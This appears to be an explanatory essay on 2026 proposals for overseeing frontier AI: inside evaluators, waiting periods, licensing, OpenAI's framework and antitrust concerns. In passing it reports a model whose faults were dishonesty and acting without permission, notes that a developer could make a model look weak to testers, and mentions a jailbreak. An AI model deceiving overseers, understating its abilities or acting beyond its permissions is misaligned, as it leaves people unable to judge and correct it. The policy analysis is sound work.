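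The evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. They would know which tests the company had run, so it could no longer hide a bad result by letting outsiders assume it had never run the test. Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and practices. In November METR published its finding that AI was nearly doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, so inside access can inform the public as well as officials.

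Each added evaluator only slightly raises the risk of someone leaking a working attack at a company with thousands of employees. A confidentiality agreement that stopped evaluators from publishing their main conclusions would be a bigger problem, and a law could forbid such terms.

### The waiting period

Amodei would make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that AI doesn't improve itself faster than people can follow. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has committed to only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the company might lengthen its own wait over time. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January. It said this had helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

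A wait of this length would probably slow progress only a little. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days. Its researchers work 1.5 times as fast with the previous model as they would without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. If they have to wait w days to use the new model, the work they do in each cycle, measured in days of unaided research, is

1.5w + 2(180 − w)

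| Wait | Research per cycle | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 days | |
| 14 days | 353 days | 2% |
| 60 days | 330 days | 8% |
| 90 days | 315 days | 12.5% |

With these invented numbers, a 90-day wait slows the developer's progress by about three weeks every six months. It would slow progress more if each new model sped up research by much more than the last, which is the situation Amodei most wants to prevent.

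The wait may be more useful as time for testing. A 14-day wait starting on February 24, when Anthropic put Mythos Preview into wide internal use, would have ended on March 10, before the public had heard of the model. A 60-day wait would have lasted until April 25, more than two weeks after the announcement, so outsiders would have had some chance to examine the model before it helped build another.

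The rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might split one large improvement into several small ones. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

A limit on the whole industry's pace is harder to write into law, because regulators would need a measure of progress that did not saturate within months. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, described the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. Many people became more alarmed as they learned about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face that month.

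### Could the companies slow down without a law?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, argued in September that AI companies did not need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He was right about any single company, since Anthropic needed nobody's approval for its 14-day wait. Amodei answers that one company that refuses to cooperate can put the public at risk however careful the others are.

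Competitors that agree to slow down take a legal risk. US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers could argue that a joint delay deprived them of better products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

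A law would remove most of this antitrust risk. Companies don't make an agreement with each other by obeying the same statute, and US courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule. Even without a law, disclosing test results is safer than coordinating the pace of releases, because a company can send its results to a regulator without discussing timing with a rival.

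So far the companies have made only voluntary promises. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) wrote that the agreement the companies signed at the White House in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. More than two months later, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement.

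### OpenAI's federal framework

OpenAI had published its own proposal on June 2. It would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to evaluate frontier models before release. Companies would also publish reports on severe risks and hire an outside auditor every year. The proposal would base the federal rules on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and stop states from making their own rules on the same risks.

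Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, analyzed the proposal line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She found that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's ability to meet its deadlines.

Suppose five developers each release six frontier models a year, and each evaluation occupies one team for 30 days. CAISI would need, on average,

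5 × 6 × 30 / 365 ≈ 2.5 teams

Three teams may not be enough, because releases often come close together. Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models on September 22 alone. If five models arrived in one week with a 30-day deadline, three teams would leave two untested. Khan points out that with only about five leading laboratories, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The government would have to hire enough staff for the busiest weeks rather than the average one.

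Some of the tests don't exist yet. OpenAI's framework does not define "severe risk", and researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or progress toward self-improvement. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it was measuring. Definitions can take years. Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting serious cyber incidents in 2022, and there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

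Published reports could start much sooner, because companies already write them. But under OpenAI's proposal a company would write its own report and decide what to black out, and the auditor would check only whether the company had followed its own framework. Khan suggests standard contents, a full confidential copy for a regulator, and someone to settle disputes over what the company removed. These measures would let a regulator catch a company that removed an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

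She also warns that if Congress canceled the state laws before CAISI's tests were ready, the country could have neither. Amodei's plan avoids this by letting states go further than the federal law in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as adding that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every safety rule. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees on both points.

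OpenAI has since called for stricter measures. On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people and said companies should have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

### Licensing releases

Under a licensing system, a developer could not sell a model until it had passed the government's tests. Anthropic proposed something close to this in June. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, which Khan compares to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for published summaries of test results and regular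 reports on each developer's overall risks.

A developer that wants to avoid restrictions may now benefit from saying nothing about a model's dangerous abilities. If it needed a license to sell the model, saying nothing would prevent the sale. The developer would still have a reason to make the model look weak, however, so government testers would have to elicit the model's abilities themselves, using a version that did not refuse dangerous requests.

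The closest bill in Congress is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join an Energy Department testing program before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

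Democrats will then control both houses, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto new rules. Supporters would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

### Who would gain from the rules

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, while the makers of the many small, customized models that businesses use could not. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, for example, that would be 4% of a company's revenue if it took in $500 million, but 0.04% if it took in $50 billion. A rule that covers only the most capable models would spare most small firms, but Khan points out that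 a startup would still face the cost when it tried to join the leaders.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that the companies did not need to capture these rules because they had originated them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Amodei wanted to slow a race his own company was winning. Karpf's distrust of the companies is a reason for stronger outside control. Sacks wants to leave safety to the developers, and said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

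Regulatory capture is most worrying when companies help design their own tests or when officials can favor particular companies. The risk of capture is a weaker argument against disclosure, which costs little and exposes the largest companies to the most scrutiny.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed outside checks on the classified hacking tests and published criteria for trusted partners. These changes would reduce the risk of favoritism in the existing US process and give outsiders more reason to trust the decisions, but they would not let officials see a model any earlier.

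| Proposal | When it applies | Who tests | Who gets the details | What the public gets | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's November plan | Start of training, start of internal use and release | Agencies or licensed organizations, with evaluators inside the company | Regulators, evaluators or both | Less sensitive findings | Yes, and training or internal use |
| OpenAI's June framework | Before release, with a deadline | CAISI | CAISI | A report with redactions | No |
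| Anthropic's June framework | Before release | Government and independent evaluators | Government and evaluators | Test summaries and regular risk reports | Yes, even after release |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Before deployment | Energy Department | Energy Department | Nothing guaranteed | Yes |
| Federation of American Scientists | When a developer volunteers a model | The current government testers, checked by research centers | Officials and the centers | Criteria for trusted partners | No |
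| Scheduled capability reports | Fixed dates | The developer, with outside checks | Regulators | A short report each time | No |

### Four models, and what the proposals would have changed

Few of these proposals would have helped people judge GPT-5, since they could already try the model. The power to block releases would not have helped, and a confidential assessment would not have reached the people who were confused. Regular public reports would have worked better, because readers could have seen GPT-5 as one more point on a steady trend. If those reports had included the computing power used in training, readers would also have known that it had not increased a hundredfold, as GPT-5's name suggested.

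Amodei's plan would have made the most difference for Mythos Preview. Regulators would have received an assessment when wide internal use began, 42 days before the announcement and 30 days before the leak. Senior US officials did learn of the model before the announcement, but apparently only because Anthropic chose to brief them. A rule tied to release might not have applied until April, or until June if it did not count the limited release to Anthropic's partners. Published criteria for partners would have helped hospitals and utilities learn whether they could apply.

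When Amazon found a jailbreak in Fable 5, the government had no quick way to establish how serious it was. Independent testers could have tried Amazon's technique on harder code within days. Officials already had early notice of the model, having helped test its safeguards before launch, and another round of mandatory tests might also have missed the jailbreak. A licensing law could let officials suspend a model immediately but make the suspension expire after, say, five days unless they produced evidence. Officials could still act in an emergency, but a long shutdown based on weak evidence would be much less likely.

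OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so rules tied to release might not have applied to it. The government's current process might also not have covered the model's main faults, dishonesty and acting without permission, because the threshold covers only hacking. Amodei's plan would have required OpenAI to assess the model before using it internally. Evaluators inside the company could also have found out how many employees were using it and for what, which outsiders still don't know.

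### Foreign and open-weight models

Amodei wants to protect the American lead while developers slow down. He would combine the new rules with tighter limits on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers. He also wants better protection against the theft of models and against rivals using the models' answers to train their own. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills for this purpose: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

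In the earlier example, a 90-day wait set progress back by about three weeks every six months. A country with a lead of several months could lose that much time and still be ahead, but the losses would add up unless its rivals slowed down too. Testing before release causes much less delay if it takes place while the company is still preparing its launch.

No US law can prevent a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights. VandeHei and Allen note that smaller models can also be dangerous, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Their point weakens Sacks's case for leaving small models alone, though it doesn't show that every small company should pay for a full evaluation. The government could test the most capable open-weight models itself as soon as they were released, without anyone's permission. The results would come too late to stop the release,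 but defenders could use them to learn what attackers could now do with the model.

### Lighter measures

Congress could also require the reports on internal models that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but every 30 days instead of every 90. Each report would give results on the same few tests, along with the number of attempts and the computing budget. Because the date would not depend on a launch, the company could not choose when to report, and marketing staff would have less influence over the message. A report on Mythos Preview would have come out by March 26, the day the public learned of the model from a leak.

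To give less away to rivals, developers could publish broad ranges instead of exact scores.

The government could publish a one-page summary of each classified test. It could name the model and version tested, explain roughly how hard the tasks were, and state whether the model passed the threshold and what defenders should do. It would leave out the targets and attack methods. If naming an unreleased model would reveal a company's plans, officials could withhold the name until launch.

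To discourage officials from changing a result later, the agency could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day the report was finished, as Anthropic did with software flaws. It could release the report itself once the secrets in it were no longer dangerous.
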